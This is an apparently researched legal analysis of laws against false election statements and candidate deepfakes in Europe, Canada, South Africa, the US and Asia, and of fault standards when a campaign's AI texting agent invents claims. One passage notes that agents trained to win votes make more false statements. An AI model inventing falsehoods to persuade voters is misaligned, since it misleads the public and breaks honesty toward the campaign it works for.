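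Sergey Salov, a lawyer, represented the Socialist candidate in Ukraine's 1999 presidential election. Just before the vote, he handed out copies of a forged parliamentary newspaper, which reported that President Leonid Kuchma had died and that criminals had staged a coup. According to *Salov v. Ukraine* (2004), the decision admitting his complaint, the trial court first sent the case back to investigators, noting that he had given the newspaper to only five people and that prosecutors had not shown how he influenced the election. A higher court overruled it, and in July 2000 the trial court convicted him of interfering with citizens' right to vote. He received a five-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, and a small fine.

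The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10 in 2005. In its judgment, published on lagen.nu, the court accepted that the report was a false statement of fact and that giving voters true information is a legitimate aim. But Salov had not written the report and said he doubted it, and the Ukrainian courts had not proved that he meant to deceive anyone. The penalty, which also led to the loss of his licence to practise law, was very severe. One judge, Antonella Mularoni, agreed with the outcome only because of the penalty and thought Salov should have checked the story before spreading it.

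Salov's position resembles that of a voter who forwards a false text from a campaign agent. The campaign is in a weaker position, because its own system wrote the message. Salov's case was an ordinary prosecution, so it is not direct evidence about fast election-time proceedings. But he was convicted about eight months after the vote, which illustrates why there is demand for them.

### Poland's 24-hour procedure

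Poland has had a fast civil procedure for untrue campaign material since 1998. Under Article 111 of its Election Code, a candidate or campaign committee that finds untrue information in campaign material can go to a regional court, which must decide within 24 hours. The losing side then has 24 hours to appeal, and the court of appeal has another 24 hours to rule. Its decision is final and takes effect immediately.

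Under Article 111, a Polish court can ban the statement, seize the material and order a correction, a reply or an apology. It can also order a payment of up to 100,000 złoty, about €25,000, to a charity. The text of the article does not require the claimant to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. One Polish appeal court has held that the article covers anyone who makes a statement in connection with the campaign, which would include an outside group that hires its own agent.

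In practice, the courts have often missed these deadlines. The table covers four local election disputes that reached Strasbourg.

| Case | First ruling | Appeal ruling | Strasbourg's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwiecień | 4 days before the vote | 1 day after | Violation (2007) |
| Kita | Almost 3 weeks after the vote | 8 months after | Violation (2008) |
| Brzeziński | 16 days before the vote | 5 months after | Violation (2019) |
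| Staniszewski | 25 days before the vote | 20 days before | No violation (2021) |

Leszek Kwiecień had fought the district office in Dzierżoniów over building permits. In September 1998 he wrote an open letter that urged the head of the office to withdraw from the local elections and accused the official of incompetence, malice and frequently breaking the law. According to the judgment, published on the legal database Lexploria, a court ruled against Kwiecień the day after the official sued. It ordered him to apologize and to pay 10,000 złoty each to the official and a charity. Both payments were the maximum, and together they came to more than 16 times the average monthly wage.

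The Strasbourg court said that a fast remedy helps keep elections fair and is acceptable in itself, but that speed must not unduly weaken the defence. The Polish judges had treated every statement in the letter as a false fact, although the claim that the official worked "ineptly" was an opinion. They had also not properly examined documents showing that higher authorities had overturned several of the office's decisions. Once the vote was over, the appeal court could have closed the case and left the official to sue in the ordinary way.

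Zenon Brzeziński, a council candidate, handed out a brochure outside a church after Sunday Mass in October 2006. It claimed, among other things, that a councillor had received 100,000 złoty in municipal subsidies for a company. A Polish court found that the money had gone to a municipal company of which the councillor was vice-president, and it treated the brochure as implying fraud. *Affaire Brzeziński c. Pologne* (2019) records that the court telephoned Brzeziński at 10:30 to summon him to a hearing at 13:30 the same day, which he did not attend. The court banned the brochure and ordered him to apologise on the front pages of two newspapers and pay 5,000 złoty to charity. It then miscalculated the deadline for his appeal, which delayed the final ruling.

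The Strasbourg court accepted that "fake news" about candidates needs quick correction, and it did not blame the authorities alone for Brzeziński's absence. It objected mainly that the Polish courts had made him prove his claims were true. In a debate on local government, they should have asked only whether he had taken reasonable care to check the facts (due diligence). The Strasbourg court also thought the combined sanctions could deter others from speaking. Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Brzezinski v Poland*, notes that a three-judge committee decided the case under a simplified procedure because the principles were already well established.

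Jan Staniszewski, who edited a free local newsletter, lost his case two years later. He had overstated a mayor's landholding (40 hectares instead of 19) and the municipality's debt, and had wrongly blamed the mayor for others' decisions. A Polish court ordered him and his publisher to apologise and pay 10,000 złoty to charity. He had only a day's notice of the hearing, but he never named specific sources during the proceedings, and his lawyer did not dispute on appeal that the statements were false. The Strasbourg court unanimously upheld the penalty.

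If a campaign's agent invented statement B, the false claim that prosecutors investigated an opponent for fraud, the campaign would be closer to Staniszewski's position than to Brzeziński's, because it would have no source to name. Its best argument would be that it had tested the agent carefully. But the judgments concern care in checking a particular claim, and it is uncertain whether care in testing a system would count.

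Short deadlines can also produce bad decisions. In another Polish case on Lexploria, about a leaflet in a local referendum campaign, the court announced its ruling at about 1:55 p.m. on a Friday. According to the woman who lost, the court office accepted documents only until 2:30 p.m. and was closed on Saturday, so she had about half an hour to write an appeal. A campaign might have similar trouble explaining a claim its agent made in private conversations, unless the vendor could search its records within hours.

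Krzywoń (2021), in *Summary Judicial Proceedings as a Measure for Electoral Disinformation*, concludes that procedures like Poland's are compatible with the Convention if legislators design them well. Krzywoń argues that courts should rule only on facts, and only when someone other than a state body asks them to. The normal remedy should be an order to stop or correct the statement, and payments should be proportionate to the harm. Krzywoń also warns against expedited criminal trials, because an accused person needs time to prepare a defence.

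### France's 48-hour court order

France's *LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018*, a law against the manipulation of information, targets the spread of a false claim more than its author. In the three months before a national election, a court can order measures to stop false claims from circulating online. The court and the court of appeal each have 48 hours to decide. Seban & Associés (2025), a French law firm, explains that only one court, in Paris, can issue the order. Prosecutors, candidates and parties may apply, as may anyone else who can show that the false information affects their legitimate interests.

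The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld the procedure in decision 2018-773 DC but narrowed it. According to the Centre de Recherche de l'École des Officiers de la Gendarmerie Nationale, a police research centre, the main reservation is that a claim's inaccurate or misleading character must be "manifest". The Council also required a manifest risk to the integrity of the vote, and it excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations. The claim must be spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means.

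Two opposition politicians brought the first case in May 2019, during the European election campaign. Seban & Associés' *Fake News* (2019) reports that the politicians asked the court to make Twitter remove a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, which said that people had attacked a Paris hospital and assaulted its staff. Demonstrators had entered the hospital grounds, but the claim of an attack was widely disputed. The judge considered the law's conditions and refused, because the tweet exaggerated a real event and nobody had shown that bots or paid promotion had spread it.

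No court appears to have granted such an order since. The French government wants stronger powers, although supporters of the existing law could argue that it deters manipulation. In a 2026 bill published by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, the government describes existing law as insufficient for removing false content quickly. The accompanying Sénat impact study cites Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 amid suspicions of foreign interference and online manipulation. The bill would extend the 48-hour procedure to all elections and raise the maximum penalty for using false news to divert votes to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine, according to an official legal opinion also published by the Sénat.

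The French order would do little about the agent in the running example. The agent's messages are automated, but nobody spread statement B deliberately, and 200 copies in different wordings would hardly count as massive. The procedure also covers only public online communication, not private text messages.

### The missing word in Canada's law

The Canadian Parliament removed the word "knowingly" from section 91 of the Canada Elections Act when it revised the section in 2018. The section bans certain false statements about candidates and other public figures. The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a civil liberties charity, challenged the new version. The government's lawyers argued that the section still required speakers to know their statements were false, because it applied only to people who intended to affect an election.

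Justice Breese Davies of the Ontario Superior Court rejected that argument in Canadian Constitution Foundation v. Canada (2021), because a person can try to influence an election with a claim they honestly believe, and Parliament had deliberately removed the word "knowingly". To justify a limit on free speech under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the government must show, among other things, that the law restricts the right as little as reasonably possible. Section 91 failed this part of the proportionality test because a ban on knowing falsehoods would have served the same aim without exposing someone who made an honest mistake to up to five years in prison.

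Parliament restored "knowingly" through a budget bill in June 2021, before that September's federal election. The change made the law easier to defend but much harder to use against an AI agent's unplanned false statements.

### A text to 1.5 million South Africans

South Africa's Constitutional Court has ruled on a campaign text message. In March 2014 the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government, reported on public spending at President Jacob Zuma's private home in Nkandla. The Public Protector concluded that Zuma had benefited improperly and should repay part of the cost, but did not accuse him of theft. The next day the opposition Democratic Alliance texted more than 1.5 million voters: "The Nkandla report shows how Zuma stole your money to build his R246m home."

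The governing African National Congress sued under section 89(2)(c) of the Electoral Act, which forbids publishing false information with the intention of influencing an election. It lost in the High Court but won in the Electoral Court, which ordered the Democratic Alliance to text a retraction to the same voters. In Democratic Alliance v. African National Congress (2015), the Constitutional Court set that order aside by seven votes to three. Its judges gave three different readings of the message and the law:

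- Five judges held that the text was an opinion about what a public report meant. Because the Act carries prison sentences, they read "false information" narrowly and limited it to statements of fact.
- Two judges thought the section covered only falsehoods about the election itself, such as a false claim that a polling station had closed.
- Three dissenting judges thought an ordinary reader would take the text to mean that the report had found Zuma guilty of theft, which was untrue.

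Under the five judges' approach, statement B could violate the section, since there was no report or prosecution for it to interpret. Statement A probably could too, because "She voted to cut veterans' health care" is a plain claim about the record. But an agent could easily turn A into "Her voting record shows how she robbed our veterans", which is much more like the Nkandla text. On the two judges' reading, the section would cover only C, the false voting day.

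### What the surviving laws have in common

The laws that courts have upheld or left in place cover factual claims that evidence can disprove. They differ more in the other features judges look for.

| Law | Subject | Fault standard | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, Article 111 | Untrue information in campaign material | None in the text, but courts must consider due diligence | 24 hours at each stage |
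| France, 2018 law | Manifestly false claims spread en masse online | Deliberate spreading | 48 hours at each stage |
| Canada, section 91 since 2021 | Listed facts about candidates and other public figures | Knowledge | Ordinary prosecution |
| South Australia, section 113 | Electoral advertisements | None, with a limited defence | The commissioner can request a withdrawal |
| South Africa, section 89(2)(c) | False information meant to influence an election | Intention to influence | Urgent hearings are possible |

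A narrow subject helps but is not essential, because South Australia's law covers any topic an advertisement may raise. Fast review matters most for orders made during a campaign, but the Strasbourg judgments require a real opportunity to respond as well as a quick answer.

How much fault courts require seems to depend on the penalty. Salov and the Canadian challengers won largely because people who might not have known that a statement was false faced years in prison. Where the usual result is a correction or an apology, courts have accepted a standard of reasonable care, or in South Australia a strict rule with a limited defence. A law meant to cover falsehoods that nobody at the campaign planned is therefore most likely to survive in court if it mainly requires corrections.

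### Chilling speech and protecting incumbents

The cases give some support to the objection that such laws protect people in power. In Salov, Kwiecień, Brzeziński and Staniszewski, every speaker had criticised someone who held public office. So had the blogger in Jezior v. Poland. Drzewicki's *Case Jezior v. Poland* describes how a Polish court ordered him to apologise to a mayor and pay 5,000 złoty to charity over comments on his blog. The Strasbourg court later found a violation in that case too. Salov complained that Ukraine punished falsehoods about the sitting president while ignoring many about other candidates. Staniszewski argued that the mayor in his case had put up with criticism for years and sued only when the campaign made the special procedure available.

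But these cases cannot show how often incumbents use the laws, because only speakers who lost in domestic courts had reason to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The cases therefore leave out claims by challengers and claims that Polish courts dismissed. Incumbents also face more factual attacks because they have a record to criticize. The pattern is less one-sided elsewhere. The first French case challenged a minister's tweet, South Africa's governing party lost a case against the opposition, and South Australia's commissioner has ruled against both major parties.

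Krzywoń argues that letting candidates bring civil claims reduces the danger of selective enforcement, since prosecutors no longer decide which lies to pursue. That works only if the judges are independent. In Salov's case, the European Court of Human Rights found that he had objective reasons to doubt the trial judge's impartiality.

Critics have also doubted that such laws achieve enough to justify the risk. In 2018 the French Sénat rejected the bill that created the 48-hour order by a very large majority, partly because it considered the procedure ineffective and potentially dangerous. The National Assembly, the lower house, passed it anyway. The law has so far seemed more ineffective than dangerous, because the conditions that protect speech are so strict that the order has hardly restricted anyone.

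Poland's procedure has been used more, and its chilling effect comes largely from financial awards. A person of modest means might accept having to make a correction but still stay silent for fear of a large payment. From 2001, the fast procedure for parliamentary elections had no financial awards. The 2011 Election Code brought back payments to charity, with a maximum ten times the old limit for local elections.

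## Laws against fabricated images and voices of candidates

Some legislatures restrict deepfakes of candidates, which is narrower than banning false statements. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, audio recording or video that seems to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. By the usual count, 28 US states had laws on election deepfakes at the end of 2025. Most of these laws permit a deepfake if it is labeled.

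A deepfake is wrong because it forges a record of a person, whether or not the claim it supports is true. If an opponent did vote to close a hospital and a campaign fabricates a video of her boasting about it, the campaign has told voters the truth about her vote but forged the evidence. Statement A, the false claim about an opponent's vote, involves no forgery when an agent sends it as plain text.

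This difference should make deepfake laws easier to defend. It is usually easier to determine whether a candidate spoke certain words than whether a bill "cut" health care, so officials have less room for political judgment. Voters also tend to treat a recording as proof, while they expect rivals to exaggerate. American judges have still applied strict scrutiny to these laws, and federal trial courts ruled against three of them between August 2025 and September 2026.

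### California's law

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice said things she had never said. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without that label. California's governor signed a law, AB 2839, that September, and Kohls sued the same day. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, later joined the case.

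AB 2839 covered "audio or visual media" that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record. It applied to content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and to some content about election officials and voting equipment. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Judge John Mendez held that the law discriminated in three ways:

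- By content, because it applied only to certain election topics.
- By viewpoint, because it punished a deepfake that hurt a candidate but not one that helped.
- By speaker, because candidates could post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer, and broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages.

Mendez rejected California's argument that the law resembled existing bans on defamation and fraud. Defamation law compensates people for harm to their reputation, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm to reputation or to a candidate's electoral chances be "reasonably likely". It also let anyone who received the content sue, even over a repost. Like the Massachusetts law on false statements, it did not have fraud's requirements of reliance and injury.

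Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state had a compelling interest in regulating them, but the law failed because the state had less restrictive options. The table lists the less restrictive options mentioned in the ruling and what each could do about a campaign agent.

| Less restrictive option | Likely effect on a campaign agent |
|---|---|
| Use existing defamation, privacy and copyright law | Could help with statement B, the false claim of a fraud investigation, if the opponent hears of it |
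| Cover only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation | Could cover statement C, the false voting day, but only once it has interfered with somebody's vote |
| Cover only checkable facts such as the time and place of voting | Covers C |
| Let only candidates who suffered actual harm sue | Little use when the candidate never sees the message |
| Rely on fact-checking, such as the notes that users add to posts on X | None, because nobody can attach a note to a private text |
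| Pay for public education about AI | Uncertain |

The state's expert testified that misinformation spreads too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert replied that crowdsourced fact-checking was already working on a large scale. Such fact-checking, like other counterspeech, works far better against a public video than against a fabricated voice message that an agent sends privately.

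The law allowed satire only with a disclaimer so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a required disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, because nobody could say in advance whether a fabricated video would harm a candidate's prospects. A fabricated video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might please that candidate's supporters and anger other voters. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video that had started the case.

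The same judge struck down AB 2655, a companion law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

### Hawaii's recklessness standard

Hawaii's Act 191 covered deepfakes that helped a candidate as well as those that hurt one, which avoided one of California's problems. It made it a crime to recklessly distribute "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote. The ban applied for about nine months of each election year, from the start of February until the general election.

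Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the act down in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* on January 30, 2026, three days before the ban was due to resume. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, had wanted to share an AI-made image of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor.

A requirement to prove recklessness normally protects speakers. In the actual malice standard for defamation, for instance, recklessness concerns the truth of a statement. Act 191 instead applied it to the risk of affecting a candidate's prospects or people's votes. Almost everyone who campaigns wants to influence votes, so the requirement excluded very few people. Park found that it left speakers to guess at the risk and officials to apply their own values. She added that enforcement would probably be one-sided in practice, because candidates would not sue over deepfakes that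 won them votes.

As in California, the judge accepted the state's interest but rejected its method. Hawaii already had a law against knowingly publishing false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, and its lawyers conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was also defamation. The state's expert agreed that teaching people to recognise deepfakes would help but said it would need more resources than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice free speech for efficiency.

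Under the act, a video's disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. If the video altered existing footage, the disclaimer also had to direct viewers to the original. Park held that requiring political speakers to include such disclaimers is itself a content-based restriction on speech.

Hawaii's lawyers also conceded that the act covered a private message seen by only one person, and Park counted this breadth against the law. A law on a campaign agent's conversations has to cover private messages, so it would need some other limit, perhaps to paid messages that a campaign sends in bulk.

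### Montana's mailers

Montana's more cautious law, *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025), exempts satire without requiring a label. Only an aggrieved candidate or the candidate's party can sue, and they must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. The ban starts 60 days before voting begins and covers people and organisations "working in an official election capacity" who knew or should have known that the material was a deepfake.

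Anyone can avoid the ban by adding a prescribed disclosure. A first violation leads to a civil penalty. The state's Commissioner of Political Practices must refer a second violation for prosecution as a misdemeanour, with up to six months in jail, and a third as a felony, with up to two years in prison.

In the 2026 primaries, the political committee Accountability in State Government sent out mailers that mocked legislators' voting records with AI-altered photographs. Some showed candidates with pride flags and large pronoun buttons, and another criticised a vote for a higher fuel tax by showing money flowing from a petrol pump. Drew reports in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that two of the lawmakers believed hundreds of mailers had gone out. Three candidates complained to the commissioner, who began to investigate, and the committee sued in May.

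The two sides disagreed about what makes an image a deepfake. Janet Ellis, the state senator who introduced the law, objected that the committee had "started with a real image of the candidates" and added to it, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). On August 20, the day before a court hearing, Commissioner Christopher Gallus declared that the mailers were satire and promised to dismiss all three complaints. The committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute announced this in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) and suggested that the state was trying to avoid a ruling. It took four months from the first complaint to establish that the exemption applied, and by then the primary was long over. Ohio's old law on false statements had imposed the same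 kind of burden.

On September 16, Judge Susan Watters granted the committee a preliminary injunction, deciding only that it would probably win. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the order found that the commissioner's promise did not end the dispute, and that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough.

The injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, because in Trump v. CASA (2025) the Supreme Court told federal judges to limit such orders to the parties before them. Every other campaign in Montana still had to follow the law. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the injunction allowed the committee and Bartel to run the advertisements they had planned for the general election.

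California's injunction likewise names only the plaintiffs. It also binds only state officials and those working with them, but AB 2839 lets private recipients sue, so a campaign that was not part of the case could still face a lawsuit, although it could cite the ruling in its defence. The wording of Hawaii's order has no such limit. All three decisions come from trial courts, so none of them binds judges in other cases.

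### Minnesota's law is still in force

Minnesota has one of the harshest deepfake laws, and it so far remains in force. The 2023 statute makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person it depicts and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The accused must have known, or reasonably should have known, that it was a deepfake. Since 2024, the ban has also covered the run-up to party nominating conventions and the absentee voting period, and a state or local candidate who breaks it must forfeit the nomination or office.

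Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video, challenged this law too. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), which prints long extracts from the decision, Kohls could not sue because no reasonable person would mistake a video labelled as parody for a real recording. Franson could sue, but she had waited 16 months after voting for the law.

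The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for guidance on that question, but the judges said they do not give guidance when they can resolve a case without it. Minnesota can therefore keep enforcing the law while the case continues, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. The case is now on hold for possible coordination with a separate challenge by X Corp., according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page the plaintiffs' lawyers have kept updated.

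Minnesota's deepfake law seems unlikely to survive a full hearing. The Eighth Circuit has already required strict scrutiny for the state's ban on false statements about ballot questions, and the deepfake law also singles out speech meant to influence elections. The state has two arguments that California lacked. The first is that a law against using someone's face or voice without consent resembles older rules against impersonation and the misuse of a person's likeness. In the case over California's AB 2839, a privacy group supporting the state made that comparison but admitted that the law went further than those rules.

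The second argument concerns how Minnesota's law treats labels. Under the Eighth Circuit's reading, the definition depends on whether a reasonable person would be fooled, so a clear label of any size can take a video outside it. California prescribed the label's wording and size, which made the label itself a burden on speech. Minnesota's approach gives speakers more freedom, although a label doesn't help once someone reposts the video without it, as Musk did.

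### The federal rule against posing as another campaign

An older federal election law, section 30124 of title 52 of the US Code, applies whether or not images are involved. It forbids a candidate for federal office, or the candidate's employee or agent, from fraudulently claiming to speak, write or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. ("Agent" here means a person or company that acts for the candidate, such as a vendor.) The section also forbids anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money.

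Public Citizen, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Election Commission in 2023 to write a rule applying this section to deepfakes. In September 2024 the commission declined and instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains existing law without changing it. The commission took the position that the section applies whatever technology a person uses.

The main ban still doesn't cover an attack advertisement that includes a fabricated clip of the opponent but openly names its real sponsor, because the sponsor has forged the opponent's words without claiming to act for her. It also doesn't cover independent groups, such as the one that hired Convos in Wisconsin, unless they act as a candidate's agents. Enforcement is a further problem because the commission lost its quorum in spring 2025 and cannot open an investigation with fewer than four commissioners.

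### Bans in South Korea, Singapore and South Australia

South Korea has the strictest of these bans. Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, in force since January 2024, forbids anyone to make or spread AI-generated sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. The ban applies even if the material is labelled or the person shown consents, so candidates can't use realistic digital doubles of themselves. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. Before the 90 days begin, campaigns may use such material if they label it.

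The country's election commission reported 388 violations around the general election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 around the presidential election of June 2025. Most led to requests to delete the material, and few led to prosecution. The figures show that officials can apply such a law to thousands of public posts in a short campaign. They don't show whether the ban deters anyone, because the increase could reflect better detection, cheaper AI tools or a more heated contest.

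Singapore's law, passed in October 2024, applies for a shorter period. It bans online election advertising that realistically depicts a candidate saying or doing something they did not, but only from the formal start of an election until the polls close. That was less than three weeks at the May 2025 general election. The law covers both favourable and unfavourable depictions, which would have resolved one of Mendez's objections. Individuals face a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and platforms that ignore an order to remove content face far larger fines. There appears to be no public record of an official order against a deepfake at the 2025 election.

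South Australia also changed its Electoral Act before the March 2026 election to restrict AI-made depictions of real people in electoral advertisements without their consent. The new rule adds to section 113, which bans inaccurate and misleading advertisements and could already apply to many deepfakes. The new rule mainly affects cases like the boastful hospital video, where the underlying claim is true. Enforcement figures do not appear to be available.

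All three governments can defend a complete ban more easily than an American state could. In a proportionality test, a short period and a narrow definition count in the law's favour. South Korea's prison terms would be the hardest part to justify if a case involved a harmless or clearly labelled clip.

### Whether a text message can be a deepfake

A text-based campaign agent can forge a person's words in two ways without using anyone's face or voice. It can invent a quotation, such as "In May she told a town hall, 'Veterans have had enough money.'" It can also pose as the opponent's campaign and write, "She has decided to withdraw. Thank you for your support." The table applies the main laws to both messages, leaving aside the court rulings.

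| Law | What it covers | Invented quotation | Posing as the opponent's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Audio or visual media | No | No |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | "Any information, including any video, image, or audio" | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Minnesota | Recordings, images and "any technological representation of speech or conduct" | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Montana | Image, video, audio, multimedia or text | Probably | Possibly |
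| Federal law, section 30124 | Fraudulently speaking, writing or acting for another campaign | No | Yes, if a candidate or the candidate's agent does it deliberately |
| South Korea, Article 82-8 | Realistic AI-made sound, images and video | Probably not | Probably not |
| Singapore | Online advertising that realistically depicts a candidate | Probably not | Probably not |

Hawaii's phrase "any information" seems broad enough to cover text, but the rest of the definition refers to what a "viewer or listener" would believe, and the act sets out labels only for video, images and audio. Minnesota's phrase "technological representation" comes at the end of a list of recordings and pictures, and courts usually read such a phrase to cover only things of the same kind. The statute also ties the phrase to material derived from those recordings and pictures. Most of these laws would apply more easily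 to a picture of an invented social media post than to the same words in a text message.

Montana is the exception because its legislature expressly included text in its definition of AI-generated content. The drafters may not have thought this through, since the disclosure that makes a deepfake lawful must describe it as an image, audio, video or multimedia, with no option for text. The definition also covers AI-generated content that seems to depict someone "saying or doing something that did not occur in reality". Read literally, that could include statement A, in which a machine writes that the opponent cast a vote she never cast. The law would then forbid false statements about candidates whenever AI wrote them, and it would face the same objections that defeated Ohio's law.

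Montana's definition also requires an intent to injure a reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. An agent that makes up a quotation by mistake has no such intent, and neither does a campaign that doesn't know about it. Language models make this kind of mistake easily. In the Minnesota case, an expert for the state submitted a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes that cited a nonexistent journal article. The expert had used ChatGPT and had not checked the references closely enough, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, and the trial court excluded the declaration.

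One argument for leaving text out of these laws is that a written quotation carries less weight as evidence than a recording, because everyone knows that anybody can type one. But the plaintiffs' expert in the Hawaii case argued that the usual complaints about deepfakes, that they convince people and spread quickly, apply equally to written misinformation. The expert meant this as a reason to strike down the ban, but it could also support extending the ban to text. However, a wider law would be harder to defend in an American court.

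Defamation law may be more useful against invented quotations. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a public figure can sue over a fabricated quotation if it materially changes the meaning of what the person said. A made-up quotation in which a candidate insults veterans could damage her reputation more than a description of her vote would, because she seems to have said it herself. She would still have to prove actual malice.

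An agent may write in the first person as the candidate it works for. Minnesota's law does not cover this if the candidate consents, and California's would have let candidates publish deepfakes of themselves with a label. South Korea forbids a cloned voice even with consent, but its ban probably doesn't cover a text that begins "Hi, it's Maria". Such a text misleads voters about whether they are talking to a person, which disclosure rules address.

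Invented quotations are also among the easier errors for a vendor to prevent. Software can compare any words in quotation marks with the campaign's approved documents and block those that don't match, so the vendor doesn't have to judge whether a political claim is true. But the agent could still invent a paraphrase, such as "She told a town hall that veterans get too much." The software would miss it because the agent's message would contain no quotation marks, and a voter would be left with much the same false belief.

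## Knowledge and recklessness when a machine writes the statement

Many of the surviving laws against false campaign statements apply only if someone knew that a statement was false or disregarded the risk that it was. Canada's Parliament restored the word "knowingly" to its law after a court defeat in 2021. In the running example, the campaign supplied accurate material, the agent invented the false statements, and possibly only the voter read them. An accuser therefore has to find fault in what people did before the statements were made, such as deploying an agent they knew made errors, or afterward, such as ignoring a complaint.

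### Four standards of fault

Suppose a volunteer prints statement B, the false claim that prosecutors investigated the opponent for fraud, on a leaflet. The law might judge the volunteer by any of four standards, listed here from the hardest for an accuser to prove to the easiest:

- Knowledge: the volunteer knew that no prosecutor had investigated her.
- Recklessness: the volunteer seriously doubted the claim and printed it anyway.
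- Negligence: the volunteer believed the claim, but a careful person would have checked it.
- Strict liability: the claim was false, and the volunteer's state of mind is irrelevant.

To win a defamation case, American politicians must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This standard is subjective because it depends on what the publisher thought. Negligence is an objective standard, which compares someone's conduct with that of a reasonable person. In New York Times v. Sullivan, the newspaper had printed a political advertisement without checking it against its own news files, and the Supreme Court considered that negligence at most.

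When the defendant is a company, American courts look for actual malice in specific individuals. Judge Adams (2026) explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a claimant must ultimately prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, not the organisation as a whole. If a vendor's software labelled a message "fraud allegation" and no employee looked at the label, the label alone would probably not show that the vendor knew. Whether the campaign's or the vendor's employees count is a matter of attribution.

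### The argument that the campaign is reckless

An opponent who can't prove that anyone knew about statement B might argue:

1. The campaign knows that agents trained for votes make more false statements.
2. It deploys one without checking what it sends.
3. Disregarding a known risk is recklessness.
4. The campaign is therefore reckless about the false statements its agent makes.

The evidence for the opening premise is mixed, since El and Zou found more invented figures with only one of their two simulated audiences. A campaign knows how training affected its own agent only if somebody measured it. But the argument is almost as strong if it assumes only that the agent will make some false statements, which people in the texting trade say openly.

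Recklessness requires that the campaign was actually aware of the risk that the agent would make false statements. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, write that a reasonable person "should be aware" that a language model asked for defamatory material may hallucinate, or make things up. But a candidate who trusted a vendor's promise that the agent uses only approved material may have been naive, which is closer to negligence than to recklessness.

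Most campaigns will have done some checking, even if only an instruction to be accurate or a short test before launch. It is uncertain how much checking is enough to rule out recklessness. It is also less certain than it sounds that disregarding a known risk is recklessness. The best evidence on both points comes from a case about ChatGPT.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor-in-chief of the website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages Riehl pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not read documents on the internet. After two more attempts, it told him that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally known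 radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. This was false, and Riehl realised within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented it.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, arguing that the company had been reckless. One of his court filings, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as trusting ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". His argument is essentially the recklessness argument against the campaign, applied to a developer.

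Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could not show any damage. Walters also could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025).

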